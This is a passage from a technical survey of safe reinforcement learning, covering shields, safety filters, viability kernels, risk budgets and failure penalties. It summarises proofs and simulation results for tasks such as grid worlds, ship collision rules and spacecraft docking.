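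They add to the state a violation budget, the probability of a violation that the agent may still incur from that point on. The budget starts at the limit. With each action, the agent also assigns a budget to every state it might reach next. Each of these budgets must be at least as large as the lowest risk the agent can achieve from that state, and their expected value must not exceed the current budget.

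In the coin model, the agent starts with a budget of 50 per cent and must divide it between heads and tails before the coin lands, so that the two shares average 50. A fatal action requires a budget of 100 per cent. An agent that takes the fatal action only on heads can assign 100 per cent to heads and 0 to tails. An agent that takes it only on tails does the opposite. The reckless agent would need 100 per cent for both, an average of 100, so the shield does not allow it.

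After heads, the reckless agent and the agent that risks only heads still have the same history and want the same action. But they can no longer have the same budget, because the reckless agent had to give up either heads or tails in advance. Heck and colleagues' shields must decide from the history and the proposed action alone, without such a declaration, so the two theorems are compatible.

The method applies the idea behind the viability kernel to pairs of a state and a risk budget. A pair is acceptable if its budget is at least the lowest risk achievable from its state. From any acceptable pair, the agent can choose an action and assign budgets to the possible next states so that the next pair is certain to be acceptable. The acceptable pairs therefore form a controlled-invariant set. Adding the budget to the state turns a limit on probability into a constraint on states, much as adding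 the number of moves left did for the deadline in the corridor.

The agent has to assign budgets, which an agent trained only to choose actions cannot do. A designer could instead fix the division, for instance at 50 per cent for heads and 50 for tails. The shield would still be safe, but it would block the agent that risks only heads. In the coin model, each fixed division that uses the whole budget gives one of Heck and colleagues' saturated shields. The budget approach lets the agent learn which division is most useful.

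*Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) had already proved similar results for known probabilities. Heck and colleagues describe that work as training policies that account for their own safety budget. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues extend it to ranges of probabilities, requiring the budget condition to hold for every probability in the range.

Suppose the designer has established only that the coin lands heads between 40 and 60 per cent of the time. Assigning a risk of 100 per cent to heads and none to tails could then bring the average risk to 60 per cent, which is over the budget. The agent may assign at most 83 per cent to heads, so it can take the fatal action there with at most that probability. If the coin is fair, this restriction is unnecessary.

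#### What the guarantee requires

The completeness theorem guarantees that, for every policy that is safe for all probabilities in the range, the shield permits some policy that earns at least as much reward, apart from an error that vanishes if the program computes the lowest achievable risks exactly. If the shield uses a simplified description of the state, completeness also requires each simplified history to correspond to only one real history. Safety does not require this correspondence.

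The ranges come from repeated trials of each action in each state. If none of 10 trials leads to a crash, a standard 95 per cent interval for the crash probability extends to 31 per cent. After 100 trials without a crash, it extends to 3.6 per cent, and after 1,000 to 0.4 per cent. The intervals for a whole model must be wider, since they must all be correct at once with the stated confidence. Trials alone cannot show that an event is impossible, so the designer must either specify in advance which transitions can occur or assume a minimum probability for any that do.

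Hamel-De le Court and colleagues tested the method on media streaming, a grid with bombs and *Pac-Man*, with between 10 and 20,000 trials of each action in each state. They compared it with a shield that treats the observed frequencies as the true probabilities. That shield often earned high rewards, but it frequently exceeded the limit when the number of trials was small or moderate. The robust shields stayed within the limit, and as the number of trials grew, their rewards approached those of a shield given the true probabilities. In a slippery version of *Pac-Man*, the ranges from small samples were so wide that no robust shield could meet the limit. Each safety measurement used only 15 games, too few to detect a small excess over the limit, so the evidence for safety comes mainly from the proof.

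*ProSh* (2025) applies a risk budget without a model of the environment, using a learned estimate of each action's risk. If the estimate is wrong by at most Δ, the agent's expected discounted cost can exceed the limit by up to 2Δ + Δ/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor for costs. With a γ of 0.99, an error of 0.001 raises the guaranteed bound by about 0.1, so a limit of 0.05 becomes a bound of about 0.15. A designer can compensate by starting the agent with a smaller budget, but this blocks more of what the agent could safely do.

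## Simulations in which agents train behind a filter built from a known model

If a filter's model is correct, researchers can prove in advance whether the agent behind it will break the norm. They use simulations to study how fast the agent learns, how much reward it eventually earns, and what it does if someone later removes the filter, since the proof doesn't cover these questions. In simulation, they can train the same agent many times with and without a filter.

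### Violations and speed of learning

Alshiekh and colleagues tested their shields on four simulated tasks. In one, a robot on a grid of 15 by 9 cells had to visit two coloured regions in order without hitting a wall or an opponent circling the middle. On a smaller grid with four bombs, it also could not stay on a bomb for more than two steps. The shielded robots broke no rules and tended to learn faster than the unshielded ones. Because the shields used an exact model of each grid, they were already guaranteed to prevent violations, so the only new finding was the faster learning.

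The gain varied between the other tasks. The simulated car learned faster behind its shield and never crashed, while the unshielded car was still crashing when the simulation ended. In the water tank, shielded and unshielded agents both found the best policy, but the shielded ones found it much sooner. In *Seaquest*, the shield prevented every violation but did not change how well the agent played.

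A shield can speed up learning because the agent no longer spends time on actions that end in a crash. On the grids, some of the gain may also have come from extra updates. Whenever the shield corrected the robot, the robot updated its estimates for at least two actions at once, and for up to four if it had submitted a ranking of three. When large penalties for unsafe actions replaced the shield on the smaller grid, the robot never reached the maximum reward, although the shielded robot and an unshielded one with ordinary penalties both did.

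Pranger and Könighofer found a similar pattern in 2026 with neural-network agents. In one of their grid worlds, the agent crosses slippery tiles next to lava and has a 10 per cent chance of slipping sideways. They tested two shields, one that blocks any action with more than a 1 per cent risk of ending in the lava and one that sets the limit at 0.1 per cent. With either shield, the agent earned high rewards early in training and fell in only a few times. The unshielded agent also reached a reasonable reward but kept falling into the lava throughout training. In a second grid world, an adversary patrols a fixed route, and the shield guards against the worst the adversary could do. The shielded agent soon learned to reach its goal, while the unshielded one never learned to avoid capture. Results are averages over five training runs.

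Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig, in *Safety Filtering While Training* (2024), studied predictive filters, which simulate a fallback before allowing an action. They put the filter into the training loop and also used it to return the system to a safe state after each run. These changes eliminated violations during training, reduced the experience the agent needed, improved its final performance and reduced chattering, the rapid switching that occurs when an agent keeps proposing actions that its filter blocks.

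Comparisons between agents trained with and without a filter can easily be biased towards the filter. *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance* (Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues, 2022) describes attempts to replicate published studies of safe learning. In some studies, only the safe agents were given easier starting positions. In some, the ordinary agents had to learn how to continue after a crash, which the safe agents never had to do. In others, the researchers had tuned the settings of their own method and left the ordinary method at its defaults. Once Hamilton and colleagues corrected for these differences, almost all the claimed improvements disappeared. They also warn against relying on a single training run, because the outcome depends heavily on the random numbers used.

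### What filtering costs in reward

The theorem by Oh and colleagues that filtering does not reduce reward in the long run assumes that the filter is perfect and that the agent starts inside the viability kernel. It also assumes that rewards are bounded and that neither the environment nor the filter changes over time.

The proof compares two ways of calculating the value of a state, meaning the highest expected return from there. Let φ(s, a) be the action that the filter carries out when the agent proposes a, and let V(s′) be the value of the next state. The value of s then satisfies one of two equations:

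With the filter: V(s) = max over all a of { r(s, φ(s, a)) + γ · E[V(s′)] }

For lawful policies: V(s) = max over admissible a of { r(s, a) + γ · E[V(s′)] }

The filter turns every proposal into an admissible action and leaves admissible proposals unchanged, so both equations take the maximum over the same executed actions. Because of the discount factor, each equation has only one solution, so the two values are equal in every state of the kernel. If a learned policy's return is within ε of the best return in the filtered environment, then the same policy, run through the filter, is also within ε of the best lawful policy's return.

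By the same argument, a less permissive filter can reduce the reward an agent can earn. If the filter blocks an admissible action, the first maximum ranges over fewer actions and may be lower, though it stays the same if the best policy never uses that action. For example, the barrier function for the toy car makes the car slow down earlier than the kernel requires, so a car rewarded for arriving quickly would earn less.

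Oh and colleagues tested the idea in Safety Gymnasium, a standard collection of simulated tasks. A small two-wheeled robot either drove to a target among four pillars or drove as fast as possible along a circle inside a square wall. Its sensors supplied 72 numbers in the first task and 40 in the second, far too many for computing a kernel on a grid. They therefore trained neural networks to approximate the safety value function and a fallback policy, and built two filters from them. One relied on the approximate value alone, and the other was a predictive filter that looked up to 100 steps ahead and required the robot to come almost to a standstill. The benchmark supplies no equations of motion, so the look-ahead had to use a simulator, whose predictions were practically exact.

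The filter with look-ahead allowed no violations in any of five training runs on either task. The filter that relied on the network alone allowed some, but an ordinary agent committed more, as did one trained with constrained policy optimization, a method that limits the expected number of violations. In the pillar task, the filtered agents earned as much reward as the ordinary agent. In the circle task, the agent behind the look-ahead filter learned faster and earned clearly more. Oh and colleagues suggest that an unfiltered agent collides often because it moves fast near the wall, and so gathers less useful experience.

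The higher reward probably arose because the ordinary agent had not found the best policy within its 150,000 steps. The theorem cannot explain it, because a filter does not raise the best return that a lawful policy can earn. The two filters were also not perfect in the theorem's sense. The experiment therefore gives evidence from two tasks that an approximate filter can be permissive enough in practice, which the theorem does not cover.

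The theorem compares the filtered agent with the best lawful policy, but obeying a norm can itself reduce reward. Yüksel, Buyukkocak and Aksaray (2026), in *Shielded Reinforcement Learning Under Dynamic Temporal Logic Constraints*, simulated a robot that earns reward by staying in a goal region but has to visit one of two moving chargers within every 90 steps. Their filter subtracts the worst-case travel time to the charger from the time remaining. As the difference approaches zero, the filter adds the smallest correction that gets the robot there in time. The filtered agent earned less than an unconstrained one because it had to keep leaving the goal region, as any lawful agent would. It lost even more reward under a harder rule that required it to visit two moving targets as well as a charger.

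The robot met the charging rule in 99.56 per cent of cases during training and the harder rule in 95.2 per cent. Most of the failures were late arrivals. The filter relaxes its condition when the robot's top speed makes the condition impossible to meet, so it does not give the full guarantee of a filter based on a kernel. Yüksel and colleagues prove a limit on how late the robot can be, but it depends on how far the filter relaxed the condition.

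### Collision rules for ships

Most of these norms are simple ones invented for the experiments. *Provable Traffic Rule Compliance in Safe Reinforcement Learning on the Open Sea* (Krasowski and Althoff, 2024) instead uses the international regulations for preventing collisions at sea. For head-on, crossing and overtaking encounters between ships with engines, these regulations specify which ships must change course to give way and which must keep their course and speed. If one ship fails to do its part, the other must make a last-minute manoeuvre to reduce the risk of collision, and this duty overrides the others.

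Krasowski and Althoff wrote the rules in temporal logic and used them to restrict which of about 50 combinations of acceleration and turning the agent may choose. When its ship must keep its course, the agent is allowed only one action. When the ship must give way, the agent may begin a turn only if a search finds a complete lawful manoeuvre, lasting up to 200 seconds, that starts with that turn. The agent must then follow one of the manoeuvres that the search has verified. The search covers the whole manoeuvre because a container ship 175 metres long cannot correct a bad turn quickly, so a turn that looks lawful at first may leave no lawful way to finish.

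Dangerous encounters are rare in recorded ship traffic, so the researchers constructed 2,000 of them, with the two ships starting roughly 2 to 3.5 kilometres from the point where they would come closest. They trained thirty agents on 70 per cent of these encounters: ten behind the filter, ten with an added reward for following the rules, and ten with neither. They then tested the agents on the remaining encounters and on recorded traffic. The filtered agents always complied with the formalized rules, never collided and usually reached their destination, during training and afterwards. The other agents often broke the rules and collided, even after three million training steps.

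The proof covers compliance with the rules but does not rule out collisions. The emergency manoeuvre reduces the risk as far as it can, but another ship could still make a collision unavoidable. In the constructed encounters, the other ship held an almost constant course and speed, so those tests provide little evidence about encounters with a ship that behaves badly.

The work also covers only two ships at a time, because the regulations can conflict when there are more. A ship may have to keep its course for one neighbour and change it to avoid another. No action complies with both duties, so a better filter would not help, and the regulations do not specify what the ship should do. Krasowski and Althoff argue that regulators must settle this before autonomous ships can enter commercial service.

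### What the agent learns from a blocked action

The ship's agent chose from a list of permitted actions, a method called pre-shielding or masking. A filter can instead replace a forbidden action with a fallback action or project it onto the nearest permitted one. All three methods prevent the same violations if they use the same safe set, but they give the agent different experience to learn from.

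Krasowski and colleagues compared replacement, projection and masking on common benchmarks and found that replacement performed best. They note that researchers have used masking mainly in games and grid worlds, where the agent has a short list of actions. Projection leaves the agent at the border of what the filter permits, and they suggest testing versions that choose an action some distance inside that border.

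Hamilton and colleagues also found an advantage for replacement. They trained 880 agents to balance a pendulum or to dock a spacecraft in two or three dimensions. Some filters switched to a backup controller at the last moment, while others made the smallest correction that kept the system safe. With the smallest correction, docking agents succeeded earlier in training but needed more experience to earn high rewards. Hamilton and colleagues attribute this to less varied experience, because these filters steer the agent away from the boundary early, whereas a filter that intervenes only at the last moment lets it explore more freely.

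When a filter corrects an action, the designer can choose whether to penalize the agent for its proposal, as with a post-shield. Hamilton and colleagues also tried a third option, training the agent only on the substituted action. The evidence on penalties looks contradictory. On Alshiekh and colleagues' larger grid, only a robot that submitted three ranked actions and received no penalty for blocked ones found the shortest route. Among Hamilton and colleagues' filtered agents, those with a penalty did best.

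The two studies' results may differ because they tested their agents under different conditions. Alshiekh and colleagues evaluated their robots with the shield in place, where a robot loses nothing by proposing an unsafe action. Hamilton and colleagues evaluated their agents mainly with the filter switched off. A penalty teaches an agent where the boundary lies, which it needs to learn only if it will run without the filter.

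### Removing the filter after training

Hamilton and colleagues tested each trained agent with its filter on and with it off. In the docking tasks, a spacecraft starts 100 to 150 metres from another and has to arrive at no more than 0.2 metres per second. The filter enforces a speed limit that falls as the craft gets closer, from about 0.4 metres per second at 100 metres. The table gives the share of successful attempts for one learning algorithm and a predictive filter. Docking requires more than keeping to the speed limit, so agents can fail even with the filter on.

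| Task | Penalty when the filter intervened in training | Success with filter | Success without filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | No | 100% | 100% |
| Pendulum | Yes | 100% | 100% |
| Docking, two dimensions | No | 92% | 34% |
| Docking, two dimensions | Yes | 73% | 46% |
| Docking, three dimensions | No | 50% | 44% |
| Docking, three dimensions | Yes | 89% | 92% |

Some agents had clearly come to depend on the filter. In two dimensions, agents trained without a penalty succeeded about a third as often once the filter was turned off. Penalties made dependence less likely but did not always prevent it. Each row averages ten agents that differ only in the random numbers used in training, and in the affected rows only some of the ten became dependent. A designer who trains one agent that is independent of the filter therefore cannot assume the next will be too.

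The agents that most consistently performed well without a filter had also trained without one, receiving a penalty for each violation. They had learned the limits by violating them, which is acceptable in a simulation but is what the filter should prevent on a real machine.

If the filter might fail or somebody might switch it off, the designer has to test the agent without the filter, because a good record with the filter on does not predict how the agent will behave on its own.

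### When an assumption in the model fails

In nearly all these simulations, the filter's model matched the simulated world. Pranger and Könighofer's software generates both from the same description. Such experiments cannot show how often a filter would fail if its model were only approximate, or how hard it is to obtain a good model. Researchers can study these failures by deliberately introducing errors into the model.

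In *Adaptive GR(1)-Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning*, Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues (2025) trained agents behind a shield in a simulated mine. A pump must run after the water has risen too high, but it must stay off after a sensor detects methane, because pumping could cause an explosion. The shield's model assumes that high water and methane never occur together. If they do, the two rules conflict and the shield has no action to allow.

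The method monitors the assumptions while the agent runs. When it observes a violation, it pauses the agent and removes or weakens the false assumption. A program then checks whether the rules are still achievable. If they are not, a second program weakens them until they are, and the first program computes a new shield. In the mine, the repaired rule requires pumping only when the water is high and there is no methane.

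| Controller | Complied while the assumption held | Complied after it failed | Reward after it failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned agent without a shield | 0% | 0% | −672 |
| Learned agent, original shield | 100% | 0% | −747 |
| Learned agent, shield with repair | 100% | 100% | −765 |
| Fixed program built from the repaired rules | 100% | 100% | −1,018 |

The original shield went from full compliance to none because of one false assumption. It let the agent's action through whenever the rules conflicted, and this caused a violation in every test. Repairing the shield restored compliance and reduced reward only slightly. The fixed program also complied, but it could not learn when pumping was cheap. The repaired shield still had to correct the agent at 19 per cent of steps, so the agent had not learned to comply on its own.

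Georgescu and colleagues prove that the agent can satisfy the repaired rules from its present state. This guarantee is possible because the method can drop some of the original requirements. Someone still has to decide which rule to relax. In the mine, the designers judged an explosion to be worse than a flood.

Repair also has to come early enough to work. In the model for a second test, based on *Seaquest*, a submarine uses one unit of oxygen per step, but in the test itself consumption doubles when 48 units remain. Shields built from the original model then failed in at least 99 per cent of tests, while the repaired shield never let the oxygen run out, partly because it dropped the duty to rescue divers at some depths. In the model, the submarine can dive to a depth of 92 units and rises 4 units per step, so it needs at most 23 steps to surface. At the doubled rate this takes 46 units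 of oxygen, two fewer than it has when the change occurs. If consumption had doubled at 30 units instead, the original shield could have let the submarine be at full depth, and no repair could have brought it up in time. An agent can therefore leave the true viability kernel before anyone has evidence that the model is wrong.

Pranger and Könighofer also give the difficulty of building a model as one reason for the limited use of shields. Shield designers have to describe the environment in a specialized modelling language that few reinforcement learning researchers know, and leave out irrelevant detail without losing anything that affects safety. The other obstacle was software, because the only tool they know of for computing shields in probabilistic environments, Tempest, ran mainly from the command line, while most researchers train agents in Python. Users had to read Tempest's output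 and connect it to the training program themselves.

Pranger and Könighofer's library, TempestPy, lets a researcher add a shield with a few lines of Python. It can generate the model that the shield needs automatically, but only for their own collection of grid worlds, MiniGridSafe. For any other environment, the user has to write the model and a function that translates the agent's observations into the model's states. Tempest also has to list every state individually, which restricts it to small models.

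## Simulations in which the filter is learned from data

A designer who cannot write a model of the environment can try to learn the filter from data. But an inadmissible action breaks no rule when the agent takes it, so it can be identified in the data only through a violation some steps later. Collecting examples of such actions therefore requires letting the agent leave the viability kernel and cause the damage that the filter should prevent.

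### How much of the kernel a filter must learn

A filter that must work for every policy needs the whole kernel. Massiani, Heim and Trimpe (2021) proved in *On exploration requirements for learning safety constraints* that a filter for one particular policy needs much less. They consider a system without disturbances and a fixed *nominal* policy, which the agent would follow without the filter. In each state, the filter carries out the permitted action closest to the nominal one.

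Such a filter has a list of permitted actions for each state and picks the one closest to the nominal action. Many errors in the list do not affect its choices. It carries out the same actions as a filter built from the true kernel if the list contains the admissible action closest to the nominal action and excludes the critical set. This set consists of the inadmissible actions, in states inside the kernel, that are at least as close to the nominal action as the closest admissible one. Because the closest admissible action is on the list, the filter never picks one further away. Every inadmissible action that close is in the critical set and therefore off the list, so the action the filter picks must be admissible.

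Suppose the toy car from the earlier section is four cells from the wall at speed 2, where braking and holding the speed are admissible but accelerating is not. If the nominal policy holds the speed, the critical set contains no action for this state, and the car would behave the same even if the filter wrongly permitted acceleration or wrongly forbade braking. If the nominal policy accelerates, the filter must exclude acceleration, but whether it permits braking still makes no difference.

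The agent also needs no special exploration and can follow the filter's current choice in every state. If the list still contains a critical action, the agent will take that action when it reaches the state, fail, and correct the list. The agent must fail sometimes, but it does not have to test dangerous actions that its policy would never choose.

Massiani and colleagues tested this on a toy model of a hovering craft with one state variable and one control. The agent began with a cautious list of state-action pairs and ran 20 episodes of at most ten steps. It failed four times, the last in episode 15. After 196 steps, the filter's list covered 57 per cent of the admissible pairs. Even so, the filtered policy differed from the ideal one by an average of 2 per cent of the control's range, and by at most 10 per cent. When the nominal policy chose actions at random, every inadmissible action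 was critical, and the filter had to learn nearly the whole set.

The theorem assumes that the nominal policy stays the same. As an agent learns, its policy changes, and the critical set changes with it. A list that was good enough for an earlier policy may therefore permit a fatal action that the agent has only recently begun to propose. Massiani and colleagues leave open how much extra data a changing policy requires.

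### How large a failure penalty must be

Another approach is to do without a filter and rely on a failure penalty. The proof mentioned in the first section, that a sufficient penalty makes the best policy safe, comes from the work of Massiani and colleagues on safe value functions, which also calculates how large the penalty must be. A value function is *safe* in their sense if every policy that is optimal under it avoids failure and also earns as much as any lawful policy can. (This differs from the safety value function of the earlier section, which ignores reward.)

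An agent that leaves the kernel can postpone failure for some time and collect rewards meanwhile. Let T be the largest number of steps for which it can do so. A penalty is large enough if it exceeds

p* = [R(1 − γᵀ⁺¹)/(1 − γ) + D/γ − L] / γᵀ

where R is the highest reward per step outside the kernel and L is the lowest return that the best lawful policy earns from any state inside it. D is the highest reward for an inadmissible action minus the lowest reward for an admissible one. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, γ is 0.9 and L is 0. If the agent can postpone failure for 10 steps, a penalty of 23 is enough. If it can postpone failure for 50 steps, the formula requires about 2,150. A smaller penalty may also work, because the formula assumes the worst combination of rewards.

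The penalty thus has to grow exponentially with the delay, so slow failures are the hardest to deter. Massiani and colleagues recommend applying the penalty at the earliest sign that failure has become unavoidable. For a robot on a shelf, that would be when it drives over the edge rather than when it hits the floor. A discount factor closer to 1 also helps, because the later penalty then counts for more when the robot chooses the fatal action. But if the task brings negative rewards, raising the discount factor lowers L, and the required penalty can rise again.

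The simulated satellite fails if it crashes or drifts out of radio range. When it earned a reward only for resting at the target distance, any penalty above zero was enough. When it earned 1 per step for being near that distance at any speed, the penalty had to be 111, because the reward also covered states in which the satellite was moving too fast to be saved. When the reward decreased with speed and thrust, the penalty had to be 136, because some lawful states became unattractive.

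If the task reward is zero everywhere, any penalty works, and the value function is zero inside the kernel and negative outside it. An ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm can therefore learn the kernel itself if it learns the value function exactly.

The theorem covers only systems without disturbances. Massiani and colleagues also show that penalties are unsuitable for norms that tolerate some risk. In their example, an agent can stay where it is and earn nothing, or take a reward of 1 and then fail. The risk limit allows it to take the reward 10 per cent of the time. With a penalty of 10, both actions have the same value, so a policy that always fails is as good as one that fails a tenth of the time. With a lower penalty the agent should always take the reward, and with a higher one it never should. The theorem also does not cover neural networks, in which a change to the estimate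 for one state affects the estimates for others. A very large penalty can disrupt their learning.

### Keeping many admissible actions open

A policy trained with a sufficient penalty may still run along the edge of the kernel, where a slight disturbance is fatal. Massiani and colleagues (2025) found that a common addition to the reward, entropy, keeps the agent away from the edge. The entropy of a policy in a given state measures how evenly it spreads probability over the actions. It is 0 if the policy always takes the same action and ln n if it chooses among n actions with equal probability. The agent then maximizes

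expected return + α · (discounted sum of entropies) − p · (discounted risk of failure)

where α is called the temperature and p is the penalty.

A policy that stays in the kernel can spread its probability only over admissible actions. Its entropy is 0 in a state with one admissible action and can reach ln 3, about 1.1, in a state with three. The entropy term therefore favours states with many admissible actions, and states that lead to them.

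The best policy for this objective gives every action a positive probability, so no finite penalty makes it completely safe. Massiani and colleagues prove that a large enough penalty makes the probability of each inadmissible action as small as the designer likes, and ensures that the most likely action in every state of the kernel is admissible. A designer can train the random policy and then run a version that always takes the most likely action.

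In a grid world with a cliff, agents trained at higher temperatures kept further from the cliff and took longer to reach their target. In a second test, agents earned reward for leaning a pendulum towards 40 degrees, an angle its motor was too weak to hold. Those trained at higher temperatures leaned it less. Massiani and colleagues then added random noise to the actions, which the agents had not experienced in training, and ran 100 episodes for each temperature. Agents trained at higher temperatures withstood stronger noise, both on the pendulum and on a simulated one-legged hopping robot.

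These comparisons are only between temperatures, not with other safety methods, and the resistance to noise is an unproven observation. A high enough temperature outweighs any fixed penalty, so the method can fail unless the designer raises both together. It also failed with some of the hopping robots, which learned to avoid falling by standing still.

### Shields computed from estimated probabilities

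*Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, published in August 2026, describes a shield that improves while the agent trains. The designer has to specify which transitions are possible but not how probable they are. After every 1,000 episodes, a program estimates the probabilities from counts of the transitions that occurred and computes a new shield. The standard setting requires a 95 per cent chance of staying safe over 100 steps. The agent uses Q-learning, which keeps a table with an estimated return for each action in each state.

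Two of the three estimators produce a range for each probability. A cautious shield uses the worst values in the ranges, and an optimistic one uses the best. The cautious shield blocks actions that have proved dangerous, but it also blocks actions that the agent has hardly tried, so the agent never gathers the data that might show that these are safe. The researchers therefore let the agent take a random action at 5 per cent of steps, whether or not the shield permits it. When random actions also had to pass the shield, the agent stopped exploring once the shield had approved one route, and in two of five environments it missed better ones.

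The researchers repeated each configuration 100 times and compared the adaptive shield with an unshielded agent that received penalties and with a shield computed from the true probabilities. In most environments, the adaptive shield led to about as many violations during training as the shield with the true probabilities. In one environment, the agent must visit checkpoints near a gravity well without falling in. The final policy of the unshielded agent violated the norm there in 99 per cent of episodes, compared with 4 per cent for the adaptive shield and 4.5 per cent for the shield with the true probabilities. Uncertainty about the model reduced the reward under the adaptive shield to 8.3, compared with 19.9 under the shield with the true probabilities, with hardly any gain in safety.

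The choice of horizon had an even larger effect in this environment:

| Steps the adaptive shield looks ahead | Reward | Episodes with a violation |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 24.6 | 47.1% |
| 25 | 22.2 | 21.5% |
| 100 | 8.3 | 4.0% |
| 200 | 1.2 | 1.5% |

In another environment, the agent chooses at the start between a safe road and a risky one with a higher reward, each 100 steps long. With a horizon of 75 steps or fewer, it took the risky road and violated the norm in 40 per cent of episodes. It took the safe road with a horizon of 100 steps or more.

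A cautious shield did not always produce the safest policy. In an aircraft collision-avoidance task, the agent explored one imperfect route early, so the estimates for that route became precise and it looked comparatively safe. The shield then kept the agent on that route, although a less explored one may have been safer. Frequent updates made this worse. The final policy broke the norm in 12.9 per cent of episodes when the shield was updated every 250 episodes, compared with 7 per cent when it was updated every 2,000.

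### Failing inside a learned model

Random steps outside the shield are hard to justify on a real machine, so Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026), in *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning*, let the agent fail in simulation. Their method, Dyna-SAuR, starts from a definition of failure and a batch of recorded data. It trains several neural networks to predict the next state and treats their predictions as unreliable wherever they diverge. It then trains a filter entirely inside this learned model, counting entry into an unreliable region as a failure.

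The agent next trains in the real environment with the filter on, which keeps it in states where the model's predictions are good. The new data improve the model and extend the region where it is reliable, so the next filter can be less restrictive. The agent does not need to have failed before, because the definition specifies which states count as failures and the model predicts which actions lead to them.

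Eisele and colleagues tested Dyna-SAuR on a cart that has to balance a pole while moving to a goal, and on a simulated walking robot with 17 state variables, far too many for a grid. They compared it with an algorithm that limits expected violations, one that learns a filter by trial and error, and one that ignores safety. Over ten training runs per task, Dyna-SAuR had at least a hundred times fewer failures than any of the others, and it never failed more than once per run with the cart. Its return was at least as high as that of the other two safe methods, but lower than that of the one that ignored safety.

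The failure count excludes any failures that occurred during the initial data collection. The walking robot's return stopped improving, apparently because the reliable region grows slowly when there are many state variables.

### Reward and safety in a single value

Rao, Jayanth and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*, published in October, train one policy for both purposes instead of attaching a filter. A Bellman operator is the rule by which a learning algorithm updates the value of an action from the value of the next state. Apart from discounting, theirs sets

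Q(s, a) = min{ r(s, a) + E[V(s′)], K · M(s, a) }

where M is the smallest margin to a violation that the agent's present policy will keep after action a, against the worst disturbance, and K is a scale factor. If the policy would later cause a violation, M is negative, and no amount of reward can make the action look good. If the margin is comfortable and K is large, the second term exceeds the first, and only reward matters.

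Because M depends on what the agent would do next, it may change abruptly each time the policy changes. The algorithm therefore updates M quickly and Q slowly.

Rao and colleagues tested a neural-network version, JointSAC, on 11 simulated balancing and walking tasks in which an adversary disturbs the robot. They trained five agents per task and tested each 300 times. The average violation cost per test run was never above 0.03. Three methods that limit expected violations each had an average cost of at least 0.9 on at least one task.

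The comparison with a conventional safety filter was closer. On the hopping robot, the filter had no violations and JointSAC had an average cost of 0.03, but JointSAC earned a reward of 3,267, compared with 1,170 for the filter. On two walking tasks, the filter's average costs were 0.35 and 0.21, while JointSAC's were 0.01 and 0.02. These figures are all for trained agents. JointSAC can violate the norm while it learns, so the method suits simulators better than real machines.

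### Learning from recorded data alone

If any exploration is too dangerous, a filter has to be learned from existing records. *Monotone Viability Learning for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wang and Zhang, November 2026) adapts the removal algorithm that computes a kernel from a model. In each round of the method, MoViL, a neural network learns which states have a safe continuation. A recorded transition counts as a success if it caused no violation and ended in a state that the previous round kept. MoViL removes a state if the estimated chance of success from it under the recorded behaviour is below 10 per cent.

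The records contain only actions that somebody took, so MoViL can miss a safe continuation that nobody tried. When the filter is in use, two further networks check each action the agent proposes. If the action fails the check, the filter substitutes whichever of ten candidates has the lowest predicted cost, but this substitute is not guaranteed to be admissible.

Wang and Zhang compared MoViL with six other methods on 17 robot and driving tasks. The norm allowed 10 units of violation cost per run. MoViL and one of the other methods, GSCO, stayed within this limit on every task. MoViL had the lowest average cost of all the methods, about 0.4 units on the robot tasks and 0.3 on the driving tasks, but because these costs were above zero, its filter still let some violations through. It also earned more reward than GSCO, by a wide margin on the driving tasks (a normalized reward of 0.58 against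 0.42).

### What the proofs cover

The theorem by Rao and colleagues applies to environments with finitely many states, where a table can store every value. In these environments, learning converges to the best policy that never violates the norm under any disturbance, if learning comes close enough to a safe policy and the scale factor K is at least (2 − γ)R/((1 − γ)δ). Here R is the highest reward per step and δ is the smallest margin that any of the safe policies keeps. With γ = 0.99, R = 1 and δ = 0.1, K must be at least 1,010. If a safe policy runs along the edge of the kernel, δ is 0 and no finite K is certain to be enough. Rao and colleagues acknowledge that the safety guarantee does not hold with neural networks and that designers have to tune K by hand.

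Wang and Zhang's theorem allows for errors in the learned estimates but limits their size. If the environment is deterministic and no estimate exceeds the true chance of success by 10 percentage points or more, the states that remain after all rounds lie inside the true kernel. If the estimates also never fall below the true chance by more than a certain amount, every state with enough safe recorded behaviour remains. A designer who has only the records cannot confirm that a network's errors stay within these limits everywhere.

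One of the adaptive shield's estimators produces ranges that contain all the true probabilities with 90 per cent confidence. This does not limit the number of violations, because the shield keeps no record of past risk and the random actions bypass it. The robust shields with a violation budget, described earlier, do limit them. Dyna-SAuR has no comparable theorem, and its safety depends on how accurate the learned model is in the regions it treats as reliable.

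For the versions that use neural networks, the evidence is a measured violation rate, and its strength depends on the number of test runs. Rao and colleagues used 1,500 runs per task. If a policy completes that many independent runs without a violation, one can exclude a violation rate above 0.2 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. Wang and Zhang used 60 runs per task, which would exclude only rates above 4.9 per cent if none had a violation. These limits are too optimistic for a newly trained agent, because the runs came from only five trained agents per task in Rao and colleagues' study and three in Wang and Zhang's.

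### What an error in each direction costs

While a removal algorithm is running, wrongly discarding a viable state does more harm than wrongly keeping an unviable one. Suppose a network discards the state in which the toy car is one cell from the wall at speed 1. A car two cells away at speed 2 can avoid a crash only by passing through that state, so the next round discards its state too. The round after that discards the state four cells away at speed 3, which depended on the state two cells away. If the network wrongly keeps an unviable state, it can still remove that state in a later round.

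MoViL therefore protects any recorded state that was followed by enough steps without a violation, since in a deterministic environment repeating the recorded actions from that state would be safe for the same number of steps. When Wang and Zhang switched this protection off, the agents on the robot tasks earned less reward and caused more violations.

When the filter is in use, wrongly accepting an unviable state becomes the more serious error because it can lead to a violation, whereas wrongly rejecting a viable state usually only reduces reward.

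Wang and Zhang measured both errors on a simulated car that steers around a circular obstacle at constant speed. This system has only three state variables, so they could compute the true kernel on a grid. They compared MoViL with FISOR, which also learns from records, and with FVI, which uses the car's equations of motion.

| Method | Unviable states judged safe | Viable states judged lost | Training time |
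|---|---|---|---|
| MoViL | 0.42% | 0.62% | 46 s |
| FISOR | 0.00% | 5.52% | 84 s |
| FVI | 0.21% | 0.91% | 2,985 s |

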